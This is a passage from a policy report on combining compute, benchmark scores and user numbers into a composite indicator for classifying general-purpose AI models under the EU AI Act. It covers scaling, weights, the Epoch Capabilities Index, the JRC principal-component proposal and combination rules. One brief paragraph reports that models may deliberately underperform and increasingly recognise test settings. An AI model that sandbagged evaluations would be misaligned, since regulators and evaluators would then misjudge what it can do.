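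Adding questions does not fix weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what a model can do. Epoch found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, but not on Chrome. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that better prompting might change the result for Chrome. One remedy is to try several scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test results, keeps the most successful scaffold for each model and benchmark when estimating ability. This seems a sensible rule for a regulator because an attacker would also pick the best scaffold, although choosing the best of several noisy results overstates ability a little.

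Contamination, where the training data contained the test questions, also raises scores. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses this overlap, so outsiders can rarely correct for it. Some tests are themselves faulty. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Safety tests are less mature than tests of general ability. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the JRC, Vanschoren (2025) cautions that many safety tests use questions written by models, and that such questions can be unreliable.

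A model may also underperform because it recognises the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is becoming more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. The evaluation organisation METR concludes in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that models' ability to do AI research is also getting harder to measure.

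Sampling error can raise or lower a test score, but weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance only lower it. A regulator should therefore extend the interval around the score further upwards than the sampling-error formula does, unless it suspects contamination. The regulator has to judge how much further, because the scores contain no estimate of either effect.

### Choosing a scale

Once each signal has a value or a range, the regulator has to put them all on one scale. Most of the methods in this table come from the OECD Handbook. In the formulas, x is a model's raw value.

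| Method | Formula | Useful when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | signals vary by different amounts, and extreme values should count for more | the set of models changes |
| Min-max | (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | the range has natural ends | one outlier sets an end of the range |
| Rank | position in the sorted list | only the order is trustworthy | the size of the gaps matters |
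| Logarithm | log x, followed by another method | values differ by factors of ten | values can be zero, or absolute amounts matter |
| Distance to a reference model | x / reference value | the standard is relative to a known model | the reference value is wrong or out of date |
| Expert-set categories | fixed points for each band | part of the evidence is qualitative | many models sit near the edge of a band |

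Categories suit evidence such as "a novice could follow the instructions", which has no natural unit. But they discard differences within a band and exaggerate differences across its edges. If the "high" band on a test starts at 75%, a model that scores 76% is grouped with one that scores 99% and separated from one that scores 74%.

For training compute, the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale matters more than most choices of weight. Take a model that needed 10^25 FLOP. On a linear min-max scale from 0 to 5 × 10^26 it scores

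10^25 / (5 × 10^26) = 0.02

On a logarithmic scale from 10^23 to 5 × 10^26, whose ends have logarithms of 23 and 26.7, it scores

(25 − 23) / (26.7 − 23) = 0.54

On the linear scale, a model at the legal threshold scores almost the same as one that needed no compute. Doubling its compute would add 0.02, whereas doubling from 2.5 × 10^26 would add 0.5. On the logarithmic scale, every doubling adds 0.08. The logarithmic scale is the better choice here because it fits the usual finding that capability grows with the order of magnitude of compute. But the score then depends on the lower end of the range. If the regulator starts the scale at 10^21 instead of 10^23, the model at the legal threshold scores 0.70.

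The case for a logarithmic scale is weaker for user numbers. If each additional user adds about the same expected harm, doubling the users roughly doubles the expected harm, and a linear scale represents this correctly.

Test scores may need adjusting even though they already lie between 0 and 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing yields 25% on average. A min-max scale should then start at 25%, which turns a score of 55% into (55 − 25) / 75 = 0.40. If Model A's test had been of this type, its score of 0.55 would have overstated the model's ability.

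### Scores that move when other models join

A z-score depends on the mean and standard deviation of all models in the table, so a model's z-score can change even when the model does not. Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%. The model with 70% has a z-score of 0.71 and ranks second. Adding three models that score 90% lowers its z-score to −0.07 and its rank to fifth. If the three added models score 10% instead, its z-score rises to 1.08.

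A model's score should change somewhat as new models are added, since the AI Act's standard is relative. But adding weak models shouldn't make an existing model look more dangerous. Measuring each model against a reference model avoids this problem. With the best model as the reference, the 70% model scores 0.88 at first and 0.78 after the strong models are added, while adding weak models doesn't change its score.

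An odder defect of ranks is that adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose Model X beats Model Y on three tests and loses to it on two, so X has the better average rank. Model Z is then added, and it comes last on the first three tests and between Y and X on the other two. X's ranks are now 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, which add up to 9, while Y's are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8. Adding Z has therefore put Y ahead of X, even though Z is worse overall than both.

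This problem is familiar from voting theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that a third candidate should not affect the order of the other two. Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. They also measured how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree about the order of the models, and how much irrelevant changes alter the overall ranking. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks, those whose tasks disagreed more tended to have less stable rankings.

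That is awkward for a regulator of systemic risk, who needs tests of hacking, biology and manipulation because they measure different things. Later work suggests that the disagreement is large. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) sorts test results into four abilities and adds human groups to the comparison. AI models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. A combined ranking would therefore put either models or experts first depending on how many tests of each kind it included.

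### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

All the methods so far need a fairly complete table of test results, but real tables have many results missing. Developers stop using old tests when every new model does well on them, and nobody runs the new tests on every old model. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Psychologists developed item response theory to solve it, by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together.

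The best-known application to AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is its slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises from there, as two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 illustrate:

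| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The ECI fit uses only test scores, with no assumptions about compute or release dates. A regulator could therefore combine the ECI with training compute without automatically counting compute twice, although the two measures are still likely to correlate.

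Models that took different tests can still be compared, as long as some models link the tests to each other. Suppose Model P took only an old test and scored 90%, Model Q took only a new one and scored 40%, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. A third model, R, scored 50% on the old test and 10% on the new one. By the equation, P is 22 points more capable than R, and the new test's difficulty is also 22 points above R. Q is 4 points below that difficulty, so it is 18 points above R and 4 points behind P. This comparison depends heavily on R. If R had scored 5% on the new test, Q would lead P by about 3 points. To limit such errors, Epoch AI scores only models that have at least four results between 10% and 90%.

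Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to 100%, remain in the index but do little to distinguish those models. With a slope of 0.21, one extra percentage point at a score of 50% corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points. At 95%, it corresponds to a full point, so a few mislabelled questions can noticeably change the estimate. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off for test designers, in which questions of equal difficulty measure precisely within a narrow range of ability, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

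A perfect score is even harder to place on the scale, because the equation would require infinite capability. Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, that score alone would place a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points if Epoch used 99%. The effect on the final index should be smaller, since the fit allows for noise and uses the other tests too, but it is still large enough that Tim H (2026) objects to it in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

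The "newly Bayesian" in that title refers to a change of method in November 2026. Epoch now estimates a probability distribution for each model, which allows direct comparisons. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The AI Act's standard for high-impact capabilities calls for much the same comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 has led since its release on 9 November, with a record score of 174. Astra, the previous leader, has 169.

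The scores have no absolute meaning, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a fixed cut-off on this scale would soon be out of date.

A model's score on the index can also change when other models and tests are added, because Epoch fits them all together, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. In Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra had 166 points, three fewer than in November. The change of method moved the stronger models by about one point on average, so it explains only part of such shifts. A regulator who needs a steadier scale could copy the method in *The Price of Intelligence*, which first fits ten anchor benchmarks that link older and newer models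 and then holds them fixed, so that new tests with few results cannot distort the scale.

It would also need to either fit its own scale or rely on Epoch's. Anthropic uses an internal version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Scores from that version are not comparable with public ECI scores because too little data connects the two (see the reference entry *Epoch AI*).

The index's ranking of models seems fairly robust. *Messier* fitted a simpler equation, with the same slope for every task, to its own data and ranked 74 models in an order similar to Epoch's. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, repeated some of its ECI comparisons with ratings from the voting site Chatbot Arena and with an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. The results it could check on both scales kept the same direction.

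Distances between models are less certain. Epoch AI suggests that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound and matters for a composite indicator, because a weighted average uses the distances as well as the order. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the ECI with METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of tasks a model can complete. The time horizon is easier to interpret, but the ECI can combine many more benchmarks.

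A single scale of general capability also hides differences between fields. In Lee's analysis, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain. Model C, the protein model, could not take most of the 41 benchmarks.

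## Setting the weights

Once all signals are on one scale, the regulator can add them up, and has to decide how much each one should count. In a weighted sum, the weights set how much of one signal makes up for a shortfall in another. People tend to read them more broadly, as statements of importance, and take a weight of 60% on training compute to mean that compute matters most.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

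In a score with two signals, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a one-unit fall in x₁ leaves y unchanged only if x₂ rises by w₁/w₂ units. On the scales for Models A and B, ten times more compute adds 0.25 to the compute signal, and one percentage point on the test adds 0.01 to the test signal. With equal weights, ten times the compute raises the score as much as 25 percentage points on the test. With weights of 0.6 for compute and 0.2 for the test, it raises the score as much as 75 points. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP that gets 20% on the test then has the same score as one trained with 10^25 FLOP that gets 95%, if they have equally many users. A regulator who agrees that compute is "three times as important" as the test might still object to giving these two models the same score.

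Weights are also a poor guide to how much each signal influences the results. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) measure a signal's influence as the share of the variation in the final score that would disappear, on average, if that signal were held fixed. When the score depends linearly on the signal, this share is the squared correlation between them. In their example, a university dean standardises scores for publications, teaching and administrative work so that they vary equally, then gives them equal weight. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. As a result, teaching and administration each have an influence of 0.66, almost three times the 0.23 for publications.

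The same arithmetic applies to AI models. If compute and test scores have a correlation of 0.7 and the number of business users is uncorrelated with both, equal weights give the number of users about a third as much influence as compute or test scores.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, found such a gap in the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. Its developers wanted reporting practices to count twice as much as each of the other three components. The researchers calculated each component's actual share of the influence, and then the weights that would produce the intended shares:

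| Component | Stated weight | Actual share of influence | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional and legal setting | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.46 |
| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The components correlate so strongly that only a negative weight on safeguards would achieve the target, so better safeguards would lower a country's score. In an index of AI risk, a negative weight on a hacking test would make models that hack better look safer. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices and the result still missed the target. Paruolo and colleagues tried to derive weights from stated importance for five indices and had similar trouble with four of them.

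Exchange rates and influence shares are both useful to a regulator, and it would be sensible to publish both. A provider whose model is just under the cut-off needs the exchange rates to see which improvement would put the model in the class, while the influence shares show what the class actually measures.

### Four ways to choose

Most composite indicators use equal weights, because they are easy to explain and nobody can accuse the developer of favouring a particular signal. But the OECD Handbook points out that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that it may hide a lack of evidence or agreement behind them. Equal weighting also gives more weight to topics with more signals, so whoever draws up the list of signals in effect sets the weight of each topic. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* uses 166 equally weighted indicators,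 of which 57 concern the environment, so the environment makes up 34% of the index. Similarly, a regulator who averages eight coding tests and one biology test puts eight ninths of the weight on coding.

Experts can set the weights instead. In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes 100 points among the signals and the developer averages the results. This brings in knowledge that is not in the data, such as how much harm a skill could do. The Handbook says the method suits at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people struggle to divide points among more. It also advises choosing experts in the whole subject rather than in single indicators, such as biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists for a biodiversity index. An AI regulator should likewise avoid a panel with one virologist and nine security researchers.

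The larger problem with expert allocation is that experts give points for importance, while the formula uses those points to set how much of one indicator makes up for a lack of another. Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, avoids this by asking people to choose between complete cases and working out the weights from their choices. Officials could say, for instance, whether they worry more about a hypothetical model with high compute and a middling test score or one with middling compute and a high score. Some weights are political rather than technical questions. The Handbook regards ordinary voters as the right "experts" on the balance between economic, social and environmental goals, and the balance between a model's capability and its reach seems to be a similar question.

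A third method calculates the weights from the data, so nobody has to pick them. It uses the weights of the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of standardised scores that captures the most variation among the models in a table. These weights correct for overlap between signals, but the Handbook stresses that they do not measure importance and that the method fails if the signals are uncorrelated. Paruolo and colleagues add that the weights are hard to interpret and explain. The developers of an OECD index of product market regulation replaced principal components with a simpler method.

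The "benefit of the doubt" method gives every country its own weights, whichever make it look best. For country c, it solves

score of c = maximum of Σ wᵢxᵢ(c), subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ(k) ≤ 1 for every country k, and all wᵢ ≥ 0

No government can complain that its weights are unfair, because any others would give it a lower score. But in a risk index a high score is bad, so the same formula would give each model the weights that make it look riskiest. Model A's weight would all go on compute and Model B's on the test, and both would score the maximum of 1. Any other model with the highest value on even one signal would also score 1. Tighter limits on the weights reduce such ties but do not always remove them. In the Handbook's example, all weights lie between 0.13 and 0.22, and Finland, the United States and Sweden still tie for first place. A provider could also object that its model was judged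 by different weights from a competitor's.

The Handbook applied all four approaches to the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries, using factor analysis, a close relative of principal components, for the data-based weights. The ranks of five countries show the effect:

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Expert budget | Benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
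| South Korea | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Singapore | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

The top and bottom of the list hardly change with the weighting method. But if countries in the top ten had legal duties, Singapore would have them and Norway would not under equal weights or the expert budget, and the reverse would be true under the other methods.

### Observational scaling laws

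Principal components suit AI test scores better than they suit most data, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the benchmark results of many language models and found that three components explained about 97% of the variation. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, which they interpret as general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly emphasised programming.

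Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from compute or model size. Observational ones insert a step, and in simplified form they are

capability = a + b × log(compute)

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + d × capability))

The values of a and b differ between model families, since some developers get more capability out of the same compute, while c and d are specific to each test. With a single capability, the second equation has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is called "observational" because it uses published models, so fitting it doesn't require training a new series of models.

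*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these laws predict performance more accurately than laws based on compute or parameter count. They also predicted performance on complex tasks outside the original table, including some abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly with scale, even though the fit used only weaker results. This supports the idea that a few components of test scores capture something real about models, but it is not evidence that those components measure risk.

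### The JRC proposal for high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, turned this idea into a possible test for the AI Act. They wrote the study for the JRC, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, which has exam-style questions with ten answer options;
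- GPQA-diamond, made up of hard questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes;
- MATH-level-5, the most difficult level of a mathematics benchmark;
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks.

The full proposal adds parts of two benchmarks that test agents on longer software and machine-learning tasks, but the worked example leaves these out.

The calculation has three steps. The researchers first standardised each column by converting it to z-scores. They then computed the first principal component, which assigns a number called a loading to each benchmark. A model's score, PC1, is the sum of its standardised results multiplied by the loadings. Since averages, standard deviations and loadings are fixed once the table is complete, the whole procedure reduces to one line:

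PC1 = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Providers could put their own results into this formula. The cut-off is the score of a reference model, for which the researchers arbitrarily chose GPT-4o, at 0.99. (With the rounded coefficients above, GPT-4o comes out at 0.98.) These are the 14 highest-scoring models, with a plain average of the four results added for comparison:

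| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | PC1 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 | 0.844 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 | 0.803 |
| o1-mini | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.880 | 0.939 | 2.525 | 0.789 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.763 | 0.611 | 0.715 | 0.860 | 2.099 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.827 | 0.715 |
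| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.779 | 0.710 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.684 | 0.535 | 0.614 | 0.823 | 1.337 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 | 0.647 |
| GPT-4o (cut-off) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 | 0.638 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.632 | 0.444 | 0.521 | 0.878 | 0.798 | 0.619 |
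| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.688 | 0.439 | 0.492 | 0.817 | 0.739 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.694 | 0.444 | 0.377 | 0.811 | 0.493 | 0.582 |

Nine models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the cut-off. The table is a demonstration on models from early 2025 and earlier, all now far behind the frontier. By July 2025, the researchers already thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference model.

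The four benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, with shares of 0.264, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.233 in column order. Their coefficients in the formula differ a good deal because of standardisation, and one point on GPQA-diamond counts as much as 1.65 points on HumanEval. Dividing the loadings by the coefficients gives standard deviations of about 15 points for GPQA-diamond and 24 for HumanEval, so one point on GPQA-diamond is a larger step relative to the spread. Mistral Large could reach the cut-off by gaining about 1.6 points on GPQA-diamond or 2.6 on HumanEval.

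Faulty results for one model therefore also change the exchange rates for all the others. DeepSeek-R1 kept running out of tokens before it could answer and scored 23% on HumanEval. That score helped widen the spread on HumanEval, which made a HumanEval point count for less for every model.

The first component explains 69% of the variation, and the next two explain 18% and 6%. The three together explain 93%, somewhat below the 97% that Ruan and colleagues found. That total is less impressive than it sounds, because the first three principal components of any four benchmarks must explain at least 75%.

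For regulators who want something easier to explain, Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version that rescales each benchmark to between 0 and 1 and averages the results. The weights can be the nearly equal ones from the first principal component (PC1) or ones the regulator sets itself. They expect this to lose very little accuracy, and their table supports this, since the plain average ranks the top 14 models in the same order as PC1. For these four benchmarks, a regulator could therefore use equal weights and defend them openly, without using principal components.

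A tiered version saves testing costs by stopping early with weak models. The percentages are only illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro does not count as having high-impact capabilities.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Those still in the running take the other benchmarks, and the evaluator computes the combined score.

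The early steps can change the result as well as the cost. A hypothetical mathematics specialist with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond and 95% on the other two would have a PC1 of 2.44, just behind o1-mini, but the first step would exclude it. The study also does not make clear whether the second step excludes a model that misses one minimum or only a model that misses both. This matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which misses the first minimum and just passes the second.

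The researchers call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures. They filled a small number of missing entries by imputation. At least one number looks wrong. Llama 2 7B, among the weakest models in the table, has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, so that entry is presumably imputed or faulty. The researchers note that nobody has fully shown how to interpret the component, and that its structure may change as models and benchmarks change. They tested how stable the ranking was and recommend updating the method every six months. Their remit did not include assessing whether the method would suit classification under Article 51.

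### General capability is not the same as danger

The first principal component is the direction in which models' results differ most, which may be unrelated to danger. Because the columns are standardised, a benchmark can't dominate merely because its results are widely spread. It gets more weight when its results rise and fall with those of the other benchmarks.

Suppose a regulator adds a fifth test, of skills useful for making biological weapons, and its results are uncorrelated with the other four. If those four all correlate equally with one another, the first principal component (PC1) gives the new test a weight of zero, so a model could go from the lowest to the highest score on it without changing PC1. If the new test instead has a correlation of 0.2 with each of the others, and the others correlate with each other at about 0.59 (which matches the 69% in the JRC study), it gets about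 10% of the weight and each of the others gets 23%. The method therefore gives the least weight to a dangerous skill that is independent of general ability, even though a separate test is most informative for such a skill.

Hobbhahn and colleagues can reply that they set out to measure only high-impact capabilities. They read the Act's definition of these as referring to general capability, which the first component captures. They acknowledge that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities.

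The reply is reasonable for the first condition in Article 51, though the definition uses the plural "capabilities" and does not specify that they should be averaged. The reply does not cover the Commission's power to designate models with an equivalent impact. PC1 could help show that a model is near the frontier, but a low PC1 is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Tests for particular hazards are better kept out of PC1 and given their own cut-offs.

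### Finding the break-even weight

People can argue about weights indefinitely, so it helps to know which disagreements would change a model's classification. A break-even weight is the weight at which a model's score exactly reaches the cut-off.

With equal weights on the raw scores, GPT-4o averages 0.638 and Mistral Large 0.6345, so Mistral Large is just outside the class. But it is better at mathematics, 0.556 to 0.476. Suppose the regulator gives mathematics a weight w and divides the rest equally among the other three benchmarks, on which GPT-4o averages 0.692 and Mistral Large 0.661. The two models tie when

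0.692 × (1 − w) + 0.476 × w = 0.661 × (1 − w) + 0.556 × w

GPT-4o's lead on the other benchmarks is 0.0313 before rounding, and Mistral Large's lead in mathematics is 0.080. The solution is therefore

w = 0.0313 / (0.0313 + 0.080) = 0.281

Raising the weight on mathematics from 25% to just over 28% puts Mistral Large in the class. The cut-off is GPT-4o's score, so it also changes with the weights. An expert would struggle to defend 25% and reject 29%, so Mistral Large's classification depends on an essentially arbitrary choice.

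The same calculation shows when a dispute over the weight on mathematics would not affect a model's classification. GPT-4o mini enters the class only if mathematics gets more than 47% of the weight. No weight on mathematics would bring in Llama 3.1 405B or Claude 3 Opus, because GPT-4o beats both models in mathematics and on the average of the other three. Qwen2.5-72B leaves the class if the weight on mathematics drops below about 19%. A regulator who considers anything between 15% and 35% reasonable would need to look more closely only at Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large.

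### Combining abilities into a measure of generality

The companion JRC study by Burden and colleagues, on whether a model is general-purpose, defines its units more carefully before combining measurements. It measures four abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. In a procedure called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a language model uses detailed written criteria to rate how much of each ability a task demands. The existing collection has more than 16,000 rated tasks. A model's level in an ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, excluding tasks that demand more of another ability.

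Burden and colleagues propose tying these levels to human performance, so that each step up means a task that only a tenth as many people can solve. An official could then explain what equal weights mean. Being one level higher in comprehension would make up for being one level lower in reasoning, and a level would always represent the same tenfold change in how rare the skill is among people. The top of the scale would be difficult to calibrate, because checking directly that one person in 100,000 can solve a task would take on the order of 100,000 participants. They therefore suggest extrapolating from easier tasks.

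The single measure of generality is either the average of the levels or the number of abilities that reach a minimum level. The count is another example of how a list of signals can contain hidden weights. It splits two of the four original abilities, separating comprehension from expression and logical from quantitative reasoning. This makes six items, so the two split abilities count double.

The researchers compared the arithmetic mean with the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise uneven abilities more. GPT-4o scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84 respectively, and o1 scored 5.33, 5.26 and 5.19. The type of mean made little difference because most of the models had fairly even abilities. Moving the threshold changed the classification of far more models than changing the mean did.

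## Choosing the rule that combines the scores

Weights affect the classification only through the rule that combines the signals. In most examples so far, that rule was a weighted average, in which a high score on one signal can always make up for a low score on another. Other rules limit or prevent this, so they can put different models in the class even when the scores are the same.

### Seven rules

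In these formulas, xᵢ is a model's score on signal i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that signal. The weights add up to 1. The cut-off is c for a combined score and cᵢ for a single signal.

| Rule | A model is in the class if | Meaning | What a strong signal can make up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ c | High on the whole | Any weakness, at a constant rate |
| Geometric mean | x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ ≥ c | High and fairly even | Mild weakness easily, severe weakness hardly, a zero never |
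| Minimum | the lowest xᵢ ≥ c | No weak spot | Nothing |
| Any signal suffices | xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for at least one i | One alarm is enough | Everything, once it reaches its own cut-off |
| All signals required | xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every i | Every alarm must go off | Nothing |
| Sequential gates | x₁ ≥ c₁, then x₂ ≥ c₂ and so on, then a combined score ≥ c | Cheap checks screen out weak models | Nothing at the gates; afterwards, whatever the combined score allows |
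| ELECTRE Tri | signals with xᵢ ≥ cᵢ have a total weight of at least λ, and no xᵢ is below cᵢ − vᵢ | Most signals are high and none is very low | Shortfalls of up to vᵢ, if enough other signals reach their cut-offs |

Three of these belong to one family. The generalised mean of n scores is

M = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more heavily, which is why *Inequality Adjustment Criteria for the Human Development Index* (2010) considers power means for indices that should take inequality into account. Values of p above 1 reward unevenness, and as p rises towards plus infinity the mean becomes the highest score.

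Model B scores 0.40 on compute, 0.80 on the test and 0.45 on business users. If its compute score dropped to 0.20, raising its test score to the maximum of 1.00 would keep its arithmetic mean the same. Keeping its geometric mean the same would require doubling the test score to 1.60, which is above the maximum.

A score of 0 is an even bigger problem, because it makes the geometric mean 0 whatever the other scores are. Model C, the protein model, scores 0 on compute, so its geometric mean is 0 even if it scores 0.9 on a test of virus design. If the compute scale started at 10^21 FLOP instead of 10^23, and C scored 0.2 on users, its geometric mean would be 0.29. A regulator who uses a geometric mean should therefore choose the bottom of each scale with particular care.

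ELECTRE Tri comes from a family of methods that the French mathematician Bernard Roy began in the 1960s. It compares each model with a profile of cut-offs, one per signal, and checks whether the signals that reach their cut-offs carry enough weight together. The required total, λ, is at least one half. A veto then excludes any model that falls too far short on even one signal. (The full method also gives partial credit to scores just under a cut-off.)

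Suppose all cut-offs are 0.5, the weights are equal, λ is 0.6 and the veto applies to shortfalls of more than 0.2. Model A, with scores of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.25, reaches two of the three cut-offs, and model B reaches only one. Without the veto, A is in and B is out, whereas both the arithmetic and the geometric mean, with a cut-off of 0.5, put B in and A out. With the veto, A is out too, because its user score is 0.25 below the cut-off, which exceeds the 0.2 limit.

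ELECTRE Tri checks only whether each signal reaches its own cut-off, so a regulator can leave compute in FLOP and test results in per cent without deciding how many operations equal one correct answer. The same is true of the "any" and "all" rules. However, exceeding a cut-off by a wide margin counts no more than just reaching it. The OECD Handbook includes a related non-compensatory method, which compares countries in pairs and then scores the possible orderings. It produces a ranking, while ELECTRE Tri assigns classes directly.

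Gates have a different problem, because their order determines what the regulator learns. If the first gate is a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, model B falls below it and never takes the test on which it would score 80%.

### A precedent in the Human Development Index

The United Nations changed the combination rule of its best-known index in 2010. The Human Development Index (HDI) rates countries on life expectancy, schooling and income. If L, S and Y are the three scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the two formulas, which Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets side by side, are

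old HDI = (L + S + Y) / 3

new HDI = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the UN made the change to stop treating the three dimensions as perfect substitutes. Under the old formula, a country could make up for short lives with high incomes at a fixed rate, however short the lives became.

The new formula also changed how much each dimension counts, by a different amount in each country. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, pointed out that the implicit weight on longevity had fallen sharply in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not notice. Anand calls the criticism "compelling".

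A hypothetical poor country shows how this happens. It scores 0.60 on longevity, 0.40 on schooling and 0.20 on income. Under the old formula, an extra 0.01 on longevity added 0.0033 to the index in every country. Under the new formula, it adds 0.0020 in this country and 0.0032 in a rich country that scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. The poor country now gains most by raising its lowest score, income. Raising that score from 0.20 to 0.22 would offset a fall in the longevity score from 0.60 to about 0.55. Under the old formula, it would have offset a fall only to 0.58.

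Critics also objected that the change made Africa look worse than it should. The index's team replied, in NYU Development Research Institute's *what the new hdi tells us about africa*, that what matters is whether the method is sound, not who looks better under it, and that people benefit more from an improvement in something they have little of. A rejoinder, NYU Development Research Institute's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), accepts that perfect substitutability was a dubious assumption, but shows that with the data held constant, the geometric mean alone considerably lowers the scores of many sub-Saharan countries.

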